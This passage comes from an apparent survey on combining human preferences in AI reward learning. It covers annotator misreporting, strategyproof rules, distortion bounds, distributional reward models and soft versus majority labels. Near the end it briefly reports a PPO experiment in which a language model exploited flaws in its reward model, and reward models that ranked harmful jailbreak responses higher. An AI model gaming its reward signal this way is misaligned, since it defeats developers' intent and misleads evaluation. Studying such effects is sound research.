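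One annotator's misreporting can eliminate most of the total benefit. Suppose ten annotators each gain 1 unit from P and nothing from Q, while an eleventh gains 0.01 from Q and nothing from P. If the eleventh answers as though Q were worth 11, the method chooses Q and the total benefit falls from 10 to 0.01. The proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues uses a similar case, in which the dishonest annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

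This worst case requires one person to claim a preference stronger than everyone else's combined. Rescaling each annotator's estimated rewards to the same size would prevent this, but it would also remove real differences in how strongly people feel. Annotators who only make comparisons can still exaggerate by choosing more consistently, because a Bradley–Terry fit turns more consistent choices into larger reward margins.

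Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k annotators can deliver as little as 1/k of the achievable welfare, even with unlimited data. The proof treats the method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and Gibbard's later extension to rules that involve chance. Under these theorems, a strategyproof rule has to follow one person, choose between two fixed options, or select at random among rules of these two kinds.

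Suppose each of seven annotators has a favourite response that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and an eighth response is a compromise worth 0.99 to everyone. The compromise has a total value of 6.93, while following any one annotator, even one chosen at random, gives a total of 1.

### A learner based on medians

To get around this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and apply a median to the annotators' weights. Their algorithm works as follows:

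1. Fit a separate linear reward to each annotator's comparisons.
2. Around each annotator's estimated weights, form a set containing all the weights that are plausible given the data.
3. For every combination of plausible weights, take the median weight of each feature across annotators.
4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

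The crucial assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature of the model's responses independently of the others. The best policy then pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. This amounts to a separate majority vote between two options for each feature, so an annotator gains nothing by exaggerating. If the developer knew every annotator's reported weights exactly, honest reporting would always be the best strategy. With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which leaves some room for manipulation.

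Let d be the number of features, k the number of annotators and n the number of comparisons each of them makes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm satisfies

gain from misreporting ≤ c · κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

welfare loss ≤ c · √(d · log(k/δ) / k) + c · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here c stands for constants that the paper doesn't specify. The factor κ is large if an annotator's comparisons provide little information about some possible policy. The factor κ* measures the same thing for the best policy only, using the annotator whose comparisons are least informative.

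Quadrupling each annotator's comparisons roughly halves the possible gain from lying. The welfare bound is harder to keep small. Its first part is small only when annotators far outnumber features, but a reward model's final layer can have thousands of features, and OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Its second part grows with the number of annotators, so a developer who doubles that number needs about four times as many comparisons from each annotator, or eight times as many in total, to keep that part constant.

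The independence assumption is also doubtful for text. A more detailed answer is usually longer, so a policy can't freely increase detail while reducing length.

Another weakness of the welfare bound is that its proof, in the paper's first version, assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as the number of annotators grows. That is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. In the Pell Grant example, the median stays at −1 and the average at +1.2 however many students take part. The algorithm again resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it would leave out the grant information.

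### Voting on one query at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, consider a model that faces many queries, each with two possible answers. They assume that preferences are linear and that a person's total benefit is the sum of the benefits from each query. Under these assumptions, they proved that a developer can settle each query by any vote in which more support never hurts an answer, and the whole procedure will be strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. This is because each query has only two options and a lie about one query can't improve the result on another.

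One such procedure is random dictatorship, in which the model answers as one randomly chosen person would want. Annotators do best by reporting honestly because a person's report matters only if that person is chosen, and then it decides the answer. For the seven annotators, each response's probability is its share of first-place rankings. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person, because Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model with random outputs can give everyone the same expected benefit, or come as close to it as desired.

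If the mix of queries is the same in training and in use, ordinary training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person as following a random annotator's answer to each query. When honest annotators always choose the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. But when their choices are noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model, each annotator gains by answering more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to. More exaggeration always helps a little more, so no level of exaggeration is optimal.

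This is consistent with the Borda example, in which two of A's supporters gained by falsely preferring C to B, because the model's task there is different. If the model has to choose between two responses at a time, and each pair comes up equally often, the lie makes it choose C over B more often. By the supporters' own ratings, the average value of its choices falls from 5.19 to 5.10. A policy that can give any of the three responses rarely gives C, so the same lie raises the average from 5.12 to 5.84 at β = 10.

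Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that random dictatorship delivers an arbitrarily small share of the achievable welfare in the worst case. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something that a large majority mildly opposes. To measure the loss with real preferences, they fitted a separate set of weights to each person in four datasets and compared random dictatorship with the policy that maximises average welfare. They defined zero welfare as the result of choosing answers at random.

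| Dataset | Welfare lost | Majority's average lead, in points | Choices the fitted weights predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 66 | 87.8% |
| Which AI response is better | 26.0% | 60 | 74.5% |
| Who should receive donated food | 31.0% | 52 | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 41 | 60.1% |

The losses are smaller where people agree more, and they are far below the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem would allow a loss of more than 99.9% with the 2,387 annotators in the AI-response dataset. The figure for self-driving cars may be too high, because the fitted weights predicted people's choices only slightly better than chance, and errors in the weights make people appear to disagree more than they do.

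The study doesn't measure how much dishonest annotators would reduce welfare under an ordinary method, so it can't show whether guaranteeing honesty is worth these losses. To use random dictatorship or the median-based learner, a developer also has to know who gave each label and collect enough labels from each person to estimate their preferences, which isn't possible with datasets of anonymous comparisons.

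### How realistic is the threat?

Paid annotators rarely know how a developer will combine their answers or how others have voted. Conitzer and colleagues agree that this ignorance can weaken the incentive to misreport, but they compare relying on it to relying on secrecy for computer security. It also deters misreporting more under some rules than others. Ranking a rival last under Borda count is risky for an annotator who doesn't know how many others will do the same. Under the mean, giving a favourite the highest possible rating can never hurt it, so an annotator doesn't need to know the other ratings.

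Developers also screen annotators for agreement, as OpenAI and NVIDIA's vendor did. NVIDIA's rule of averaging the three closest ratings would cancel the exaggerated 10, 1 and 1 in the seven-annotator example. However, these checks create a different reason to misreport, because an annotator who may lose work for disagreeing does better to report what others will probably say. Some researchers have proposed payments that reward honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical.

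Annotators have a reason to misreport strategically only if they also care how the model behaves. Someone who is paid by the task and will never use the model may have nothing to gain from changing it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether annotators have genuine preferences before deciding how to combine them.

People who give feedback on a product they use have more reason to care how it behaves. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that 76% had used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Their feedback was mostly about the system's performance, and fewer raised social or ethical concerns. The interface collects each person's feedback separately, which discourages collective action, although users could still organise elsewhere.

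Users can also open several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues note that voting theory treats this as a separate problem, and a strategyproof rule doesn't necessarily solve it. Under random dictatorship, for instance, a person with two accounts is twice as likely to decide the answer as a person with one.

The problems developers have reported with user feedback don't involve strategic misreporting. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a commercial chatbot, found that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups would learn to be wordy and flattering. Because of such biases and a failed experiment, the developers decided against training directly on these signals and now use them only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses, which also limits how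 much a dishonest user could influence the model.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes checking the quality of users' labels by showing them answers from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This is more likely to catch careless users than strategic ones, because a user who wants to change the model's political views, for example, may still agree with everyone else about which answers are well written.

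The concern that annotators might misreport their preferences to steer a model rests on theory. There seem to be no publicly documented cases. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a false answer looks the same as a sincere minority opinion, and researchers can't find a pattern in an annotator's answers if the dataset doesn't record who gave each label.

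## How much welfare can each rule lose?

A response's welfare is its average utility across everyone it affects, and a policy's welfare is the average welfare of the responses it gives. Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose. It is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare the rule delivers, for whichever utilities make this ratio largest. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the rule may deliver only half of the highest achievable welfare.

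Averaging ratings has a distortion of 1, meaning it loses no welfare, if people honestly report utilities on a common scale. No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee this in general. Maximal lotteries come as close as any such rule can. Standard reward learning on pooled labels can do far worse, mainly when annotators compare responses that the reference model would rarely produce.

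### Equal votes, unequal stakes

Suppose ten people choose between X and Y. Six prefer X, four prefer Y, and each person values the response they reject at 0.

| | Value of X to its six supporters | Value of Y to its four supporters | Welfare of X | Welfare of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X's supporters care more | 1 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Y's supporters care more | 0.1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.40 |

If people always choose what they prefer, X gets 60% of the votes whichever side cares more. A rule that picks X loses nothing when X's supporters care more, but when Y's supporters care more, it yields a welfare of 0.06 instead of 0.40, a ratio of 6.7. Lowering the weaker side's utility below 0.1 increases this ratio without limit. A rule that picks Y has the same problem when X's supporters care more. In either case, tossing a coin yields at least half of the achievable welfare on average.

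In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang note that when choices are perfectly consistent, Borda count has infinite distortion, as does every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner, such as Copeland. Randomised rules do better, but their worst-case loss still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of responses.

### How inconsistent choices reveal intensity

The bounds improve if people sometimes choose the response they like less. Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person chooses x over y with probability

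σ(η · (u(x) − u(y)))

The parameter η measures how closely choices follow utility. (The paper calls it β, but it is not the β in the formula for the trained policy.) At η = 5, someone who values X 0.1 above Y chooses X 62% of the time, and with a gap of 1, they choose it 99% of the time. X then gets 75% of the votes when its supporters care more and 38% when Y's supporters do, so the better response now wins a majority in both cases.

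Comparisons still give strong preferences too little weight, because the logistic curve flattens as the utility gap grows. At η = 5, one person with a gap of 1 raises the probability 49 percentage points above one half, while ten people with gaps of 0.1 add about 12 points each, or 122 in total, even though their gaps also sum to 1. If the probability rose linearly with the gap, the average gap could be calculated exactly from vote shares.

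The proof that every rule must lose something uses this flattening. Suppose about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. At η = 5, every pair then splits 50–50, so the comparisons contain no clue about which response is special. With many responses, a rule can only guess, and it nearly always picks one with a welfare of 0.08 when the special response would have delivered 0.20. The ratio is 2.48. Making the majority's utilities smaller, and adjusting the group sizes to keep the votes even, brings it up to

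D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For large η, this is about η/2. No rule can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per person.

### The bounds for each rule

Maximal lotteries, the target of Nash learning (NLHF), achieve exactly D(η). The proof replaces the logistic curve with a straight-line limit. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(η(u − v)) − ½ ≤ η · (L·u − ℓ·v)

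where L = ¼ is the slope of σ at zero and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η is its average slope up to the largest possible gap. A maximal lottery gets at least half the votes against any other policy, including the one with the highest welfare. Averaging the inequality over people then gives

L · (welfare of the lottery) ≥ ℓ · (highest achievable welfare)

so the ratio is at most L/ℓ, which equals D(η).

For Borda count, and so for standard reward learning without a KL penalty, the proof uses the inequality twice. The Borda winner gets at least half the votes against an average opponent, and it does at least as well against that opponent as the response with the highest welfare does. Each step can lose a factor of D(η), so the distortion is at most D(η)². Gölz and colleagues also proved that the distortion always exceeds D(η) and is at least about η when η is large. This lower bound is twice the figure for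 maximal lotteries, but far below the upper bound of roughly η²/4.

They leave the distortion of Copeland's rule for later work, but the same inequality bounds it. If one response beats another by majority, its welfare is at least 1/D(η) of the other's. A Condorcet winner therefore has a distortion of at most D(η). When there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, a response with the highest Copeland score either beats the welfare-maximising response or beats another response that does, so its distortion is at most D(η)². These bounds apply to majority labels from panels large enough to reproduce the population's majorities.

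| η | Chance of choosing the preferred response at a gap of 1 | At a gap of 0.1 | Distortion of maximal lotteries, the best possible | Upper bound for Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 55% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99% | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More careful annotators thus make the guarantees worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

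### When the policy must stay near a reference model

Under a KL penalty, the fair comparison is with the best policy within the same KL distance of the reference model. Maximal lotteries keep their bound of D(η) for every reference model, KL limit and way of choosing pairs. The proof requires only that the lottery's opponents include the best permitted policy.

Standard reward learning has no such protection, and its distortion can grow exponentially with η. The proof uses three responses, which we can illustrate at η = 10:

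| | Value to 4,999 people in 5,000 | Value to one person in 5,000 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular answer | 1 | 0 | 0.9998 |
| Useful answer | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Niche answer | 0 | 1 | 0.0002 |

The popular answer wins nearly every comparison. The niche answer beats it 0.0245% of the time, because it has one devoted supporter, and the useful answer beats it 0.0223% of the time. In a direct comparison, 73% would choose the useful answer over the niche one. But if the popular answer appears in the data 25,000 times as often as either of the others, direct comparisons between those two are too rare to affect the result, and the niche answer gets a higher reward than the useful one.

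This mistake would be harmless if the policy could give the popular answer. But suppose the reference model almost never gives that answer, and gives the useful and niche answers half the time each. A KL limit of log 2 then lets the policy switch entirely to the useful or the niche answer, but keeps the popular answer rare. Training therefore moves the policy to the niche answer, which yields about 1/500 of the achievable welfare.

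The distortion of standard reward learning can be unbounded, even at a fixed η, if the developer doesn't choose the two responses in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues see a similar risk for the LMArena leaderboard, which deliberately collects more votes on new and highly ranked models.

### The 2026 reply

In the example, annotators almost always see an answer that the reference model almost never gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues attribute the exponential loss to this mismatch. Their finding doesn't contradict the 2025 paper, which left open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model itself.

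The reply studies a version of RLHF that clips extreme values of the learned reward before training the policy. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparison data and how often the reference model produces it. In a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is proportional to η · B, apart from logarithmic factors. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant times η. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that this is the same order of growth as for maximal lotteries, though the exact factor differs. The conditions they give include unlimited comparisons, independent sampling of the two responses and η of at least 1.

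So whether RLHF is "decent", as the paper's subtitle puts it, depends on the data. InstructGPT's contractors ranked the model's own responses, which is close to the favourable case. OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that people had written, so the mismatch may be larger for a model trained on those rankings.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss in its summary for general readers as "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". But B can grow quickly with the length of the text. If the source of the compared answers gives each word a probability 10% higher than the reference model does, a 500-word answer has a log ratio of about 48. The bound may therefore guarantee little if every wording counts as a separate response, even when the two sources write similar answers.

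### Is distortion the right yardstick?

Distortion describes the worst case, and the examples behind it require carefully balanced groups, so ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues treated 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and simulated one comparison per person. At η = 4, they trained a policy with NLHF and measured its distortion separately for six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The highest group figure averaged 1.27, although the bound is 2.07 even for the population as a whole. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all possible answers to a prompt, so this result is only weak evidence about language models.

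The ratio also depends on what counts as zero utility. If the seven annotators' ratings of A, B and C are utilities, choosing B, the Borda winner, instead of C gives a ratio of 1.06. Rescaling the ratings from 1–10 to 0–1 raises the ratio to 1.08 without changing anyone's preferences.

A more basic problem is that one person's utilities may not be comparable with another's. The bounds assume that everyone has the same η, so more consistent choices are treated as stronger preferences. Suppose two people both value one response 0.5 above another, but a careful one has η = 5 and a hasty one has η = 1. The careful person chooses it 92% of the time and the hasty person 62%, so the careful person has about 3.5 times as much influence on the average vote share.

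Even when utilities can be compared across people, the option with the highest average utility can leave some people badly off. In the coffee study, when simulated choices always followed the ratings, policies trained for the whole population produced higher average welfare than serving the four coffees at random, but lower welfare for several groups. As a result, random serving had a worst-group distortion of 1.12, lower than the 1.28 for NLHF.

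Brodkey and colleagues reduced this figure to 1.08 with a single policy that uses each user's group memberships. They proved that, with enough data, its distortion is at most D(η) for every listed group at once, compared with the best fixed policy for that group. The advantage is clearest when half the users value only one response and half value only another. Any policy that treats all users alike then delivers average welfare of 0.5, while one that uses each user's group can deliver 1. But the developer must choose the groups in advance and know who belongs to them.

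### Why egalitarian aims need more than one comparison

Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the equal response has higher Nash welfare, which is the product of people's utilities. For two people, it is 2 × 2 = 4 for the equal response and 3 × 1 = 3 for the unequal one. A developer could instead subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average. With a multiple of 0.5, the equal response scores 2 and the unequal one 1.5.

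To use such a measure, a developer must know how utilities vary between people, and one comparison per person can't show this. In one hypothetical population, half the people want left-leaning answers, half want right-leaning ones, and nobody minds how long they are. In another, half want long answers, half want short ones, and nobody minds the political slant. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. An egalitarian developer would give politically neutral answers to the first population and medium-length answers to the second, but can't tell from the votes which population is which.

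Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that two comparisons per person can solve this problem. In the paper's model, they are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, given enough people. Suppose each person chooses twice between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. In the politically divided population, each person picks the same side both times, while in the other population, people choose at random and pick the same side twice only half the time.

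A single graded comparison can also be enough to tell the two populations apart, because everyone in the politically divided one would report a strong preference between the two slants and nobody in the other would.

In the same model, one comparison per person is enough to identify the response with the highest average utility. This is consistent with the lower bound of D(η) because the model has extra assumptions. Utilities are linear in known features, and the developer can ask about any combination of those features. Everyone's weight vector also has the same length, so no one can care more than anyone else about everything. This last assumption removes much of the variation in intensity that makes the general problem hard, including cases like the Pell Grant.

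Collecting a second comparison from each person doesn't help a developer who then pools all the labels. Gölz and colleagues proved that with two or more comparisons per person, the bound of D(η) still holds for any rule that rarely picks a response that loses to every other by majority, including Borda count and maximal lotteries. To do better, a rule has to take into account which answers came from the same person.

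### Best-of-three choices and response times

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal a split in preferences that pairwise comparisons miss, even if each person answers only once. Suppose half the people prefer B to both A and a near-copy of A, the other half prefer either version of A to B, and nobody cares which version they get. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if everyone were indifferent among all three. In a three-way choice, however, B gets 50% and each version of A gets 25%, whereas indifferent people would choose each response a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable assumptions about the structure of preferences, best-of-three choices identify the distribution of preferences almost completely.

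Response times give information about how strongly a person prefers an option, without an extra question. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold b in favour of one option. The evidence builds up faster when the utility gap is larger, so people decide sooner when their preference is stronger. The choices alone, without the response times, follow the Bradley–Terry model with η = 2b.

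The method counts each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time. At b = 1, the weight is 4.0 for an answer after 0.2 time units, 1.0 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit. The average of these weighted choices is an unbiased estimate of the average utility gap, even with one anonymous choice per person. The response times can also be used to estimate b. If utilities are linear in known features, the distortion falls to 1 as the data grow.

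One test of the method used 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate the relative importance of money and delay to the average participant. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target, against about 0.993 for a Bradley–Terry fit, which ignores response times. The angular errors were about 4 and 7 degrees, so ignoring response times did little harm here.

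Response times are harder to interpret when annotators compare AI answers than when they choose between payments, because a long answer takes longer to read however strongly the annotator feels about it. The method also assumes that all annotators have the same threshold, although some people are more cautious than others. And if annotators learned that fast choices count for more, they could exaggerate their preferences by clicking quickly. Echenique and colleagues note that standard preference datasets don't yet record response times.

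## What do experiments on real annotations show?

Most experiments compare majority labels with vote shares as training targets. Models trained on vote shares match the split among annotators more closely, but they pick the most popular answer about as often as models trained on majority labels. Much of this evidence comes from image and text classification. There is less evidence on reward models, and it is more mixed. Few studies measure how the choice of target affects a policy trained with the reward model.

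### Reward margins when annotators are divided

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either combined labels or every annotation separately, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

Ideally, a reward model would give much smaller margins to pairs that divide annotators than to pairs on which they agree. A regression model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings gave an average margin of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 when they were divided. The margin was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

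Training on every annotation made the model less confident in general. On MultiPref, the average probability that a Bradley–Terry model gave to its preferred response fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties. But small margins still didn't identify the divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random divided pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Every single-reward model they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, whichever labels it learned from.

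A margin near zero can mean that annotators are indifferent or that they disagree. Four annotators produce an even vote if they all call a pair a tie, or if two strongly prefer one response and two strongly prefer the other. One number per response can't distinguish the two cases.

The causes of disagreement suggest that a model could predict some of it from the text. In a sample of MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues attributed the disagreement to length in 38% of cases, and to formatting, vague requests and differences between two refusals in 20% each. Errors in the responses contributed to the disagreement in only 14%.

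### Learning a range of rewards

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues had proposed reward models that output a range of possible rewards for each response, a method they call distributional preference learning. In the simpler version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

P(a beats b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the recorded choices most probable. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced reward levels.

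In their test on jailbreak prompts, the ordinary model ranked the harmful response higher 25% of the time. Learning a distribution didn't lower this rate by itself. Ranking responses by the distribution's average raised it to 31% for the bell-curve version and 32% for the other. Ranking them by the distribution's first percentile instead lowered the rates to 20% and 13%.

The first percentile of a bell curve is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. Suppose a harmful response scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, giving it a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Its first percentile is −1.33. A safe response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 has a first percentile of −0.20, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean.

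This caution suits responses that could do harm, but it penalises any response that divides people. In the Pell Grant example, most users assign −1 to mentioning the grant, so the first percentile is also −1. A cautious ranking would therefore leave the grant out, as majority voting does.

The learned distributions can also show that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in reward the responses themselves explain. With the bell-curve version, this share was 89% for helpfulness labels alone, 77% for harmlessness labels alone and 53% for the mixture.

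When Zhang and colleagues tried the bell-curve method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it detected divided pairs slightly better than chance but agreed with annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65–68% for ordinary Bradley–Terry models. One difficulty is that win-or-lose labels don't determine the spread of the reward difference. A 60% vote share fits a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1 as well as it fits a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.

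Zhang and colleagues therefore used the strength of each preference. They counted a reward difference within 0.5 of zero as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. The two distributions above now have different predicted tie rates, 37% for the first and 10% for the second. This change raised AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. A model that predicted how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These scores are better than chance but too low to identify divided pairs reliably.

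Fang and colleagues fix the scale differently. They add two yes-or-no labels per response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response passes the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 16%, its quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

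With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to 78–82%, from 72% for Bradley–Terry. A bell-curve model without the extra labels reached 73%. However, the extra labels came from other AI models, one of which scores 93% on RewardBench by itself. The baselines were trained without these labels, so the gain may come more from the stronger models' quality labels than from modelling disagreement.

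Another approach trains several reward models and gives each a weight. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) require the weighted share of models that prefer a response to match the share of annotators who do. For the seven annotators, three models that rank the responses ABC, BCA and CBA, with weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, would match every vote share exactly, which no single Bradley–Terry model can do. The method doesn't require records of who gave which label.

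In experiments, these ensembles matched vote shares more closely than the best possible single ranking. That standard is easy to beat because a single ranking predicts either 100% or 0% for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model trained on soft labels can also predict 60% for a 60–40 pair. Unlike that model, an ensemble lets a developer train a separate policy on each reward model, then show users several answers or choose among the policies at random.

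### Vote shares or majority labels for reward models?

Fang and colleagues also compared ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on soft and majority labels. The table shows RewardBench results for their smallest model, which has 1 billion parameters. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

| Training data | Voters per pair | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier, soft | Brier, majority |
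|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 4 people | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2 | 3–5 people | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | Up to 3 people | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM | 10 reward models | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Majority labels and soft labels each give higher accuracy on two of the four datasets, while soft labels give better probabilities on three. The accuracy results don't seem stable. On MultiPref, majority labels also led with the 3-billion-parameter model, 75.9% to 71.7%, but soft labels led with the 8-billion-parameter model, 72.6% to 69.0%. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the accuracy of the smallest models never differed by more than one point.

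The HelpSteer3 result is another reason for caution. If NVIDIA released only the scores that passed its filter, soft and majority labels in that dataset differ only on pairs with weak, opposing preferences. A 4.3-point difference seems large for such a small change in the labels, so some of it may be chance. The PersonalLLM result concerns disagreement among AI models, not people.

In the same study, the researchers also used each MultiPref reward model to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on 20,000 prompts with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, to evaluate answers to 500 other prompts. Soft and majority labels did about equally well when the reward models only picked the best of several ready-made answers. During PPO training, however, answer quality soon fell with majority labels, which the researchers attribute to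 the language model exploiting flaws in the reward model. They report no such rapid decline with soft labels.

This supports the worry that majority labels make rewards too extreme, but the label type may not be the only cause of the decline. Majority labels produce larger margins, so the same KL penalty restrains the policy less. A stronger penalty might have prevented some of the decline. Also, the judge is an AI model trained on GPT-4's ratings, so its scores don't show whether the answers suited more of the annotators.

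### Indirect evidence from classification

Studies of classifiers use more annotators per item and give clearer results. But they are only indirect evidence about reward models, because a classifier chooses among fixed categories and isn't used to train another model.

In their image experiments, with about 50 labels per image, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 0.019 with soft labels and 0.082 with majority labels, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.9% and 85.7%. When they kept only five votes per image, training on one vote at a time worked slightly better than training on the average, although this result comes from just five training runs.

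*Distributions In, Distributions Out* compared the two targets on three datasets, with averages of 7, 50 and 100 annotators per item. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the annotators' distribution by 32% on average. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the dataset with 100 annotators and was effectively unchanged on the other two.

Soft labels help less when each item has few annotators. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), they only slightly improved the calibration of a hate-speech classifier trained on posts with one to five labels each, and the classifier remained too confident on many posts that annotators disagreed about.

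Some reported gains from soft labels may also come from better annotation. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing old labels, new majority labels and new soft labels. In one dataset, on images where the new annotators agreed, replacing the old labels with new majority labels raised accuracy by 9 to 14 points. Switching to soft labels added another 6 or 7 points.

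How many annotators are enough depends on the goal. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each. Annotators had judged whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli trained models on random subsets of the labels and measured how much of the improvement from all 100 each subset achieved:

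| Annotators per item | Matching the vote shares | Predicting which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

Panels of three to five annotators, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer, would therefore provide most of the first benefit but little more than half of the second. The pattern was similar in a dataset of safety judgments. The experiment kept the number of items fixed, so it doesn't show whether a developer with a limited budget should buy more labels per item or more items.

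### Can later calibration replace soft labels?

A developer may be able to correct a model's confidence after training it on majority labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,553 Instagram comments. Five annotators had rated the severity of cyberbullying in each comment, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The researchers estimated that even a perfect model would have a Brier score of 0.069, because the five annotators are a sample of the people who might have judged the comment.

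| Method | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no correction | 0.294 | 0% |
| One overall confidence adjustment | 0.182 | 50% |
| 12-number adjustment fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares, then the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

The overall adjustment, called temperature scaling, divides all the model's raw scores by one number and doesn't need vote shares. The 12-number adjustment uses vote shares, but it worked almost as well when the researchers fitted it to one annotator's label per comment instead, with a Brier score of 0.146. So a developer may be able to correct a model's confidence without several labels for every item.

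If a reward model's margins are too large, temperature scaling divides every reward by the same number above 1, which has the same effect on the policy as strengthening the KL penalty. This can correct the overall size of the margins, but it can't change which response ranks first or shrink the margins only for pairs on which annotators disagree. This limit shows in Kohli's results, where temperature scaling raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement only from 0.487 to 0.491, while training on soft labels raised it to 0.643.

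Bisharat and colleagues also used an irony dataset that records annotators' gender. A model trained to predict the distribution of labels matched both men's and women's judgments better than one trained on the majority label, but it didn't narrow the gap between the two groups. A single prediction for each comment can't match both groups when they disagree.

### How the choice of test can favour majority labels

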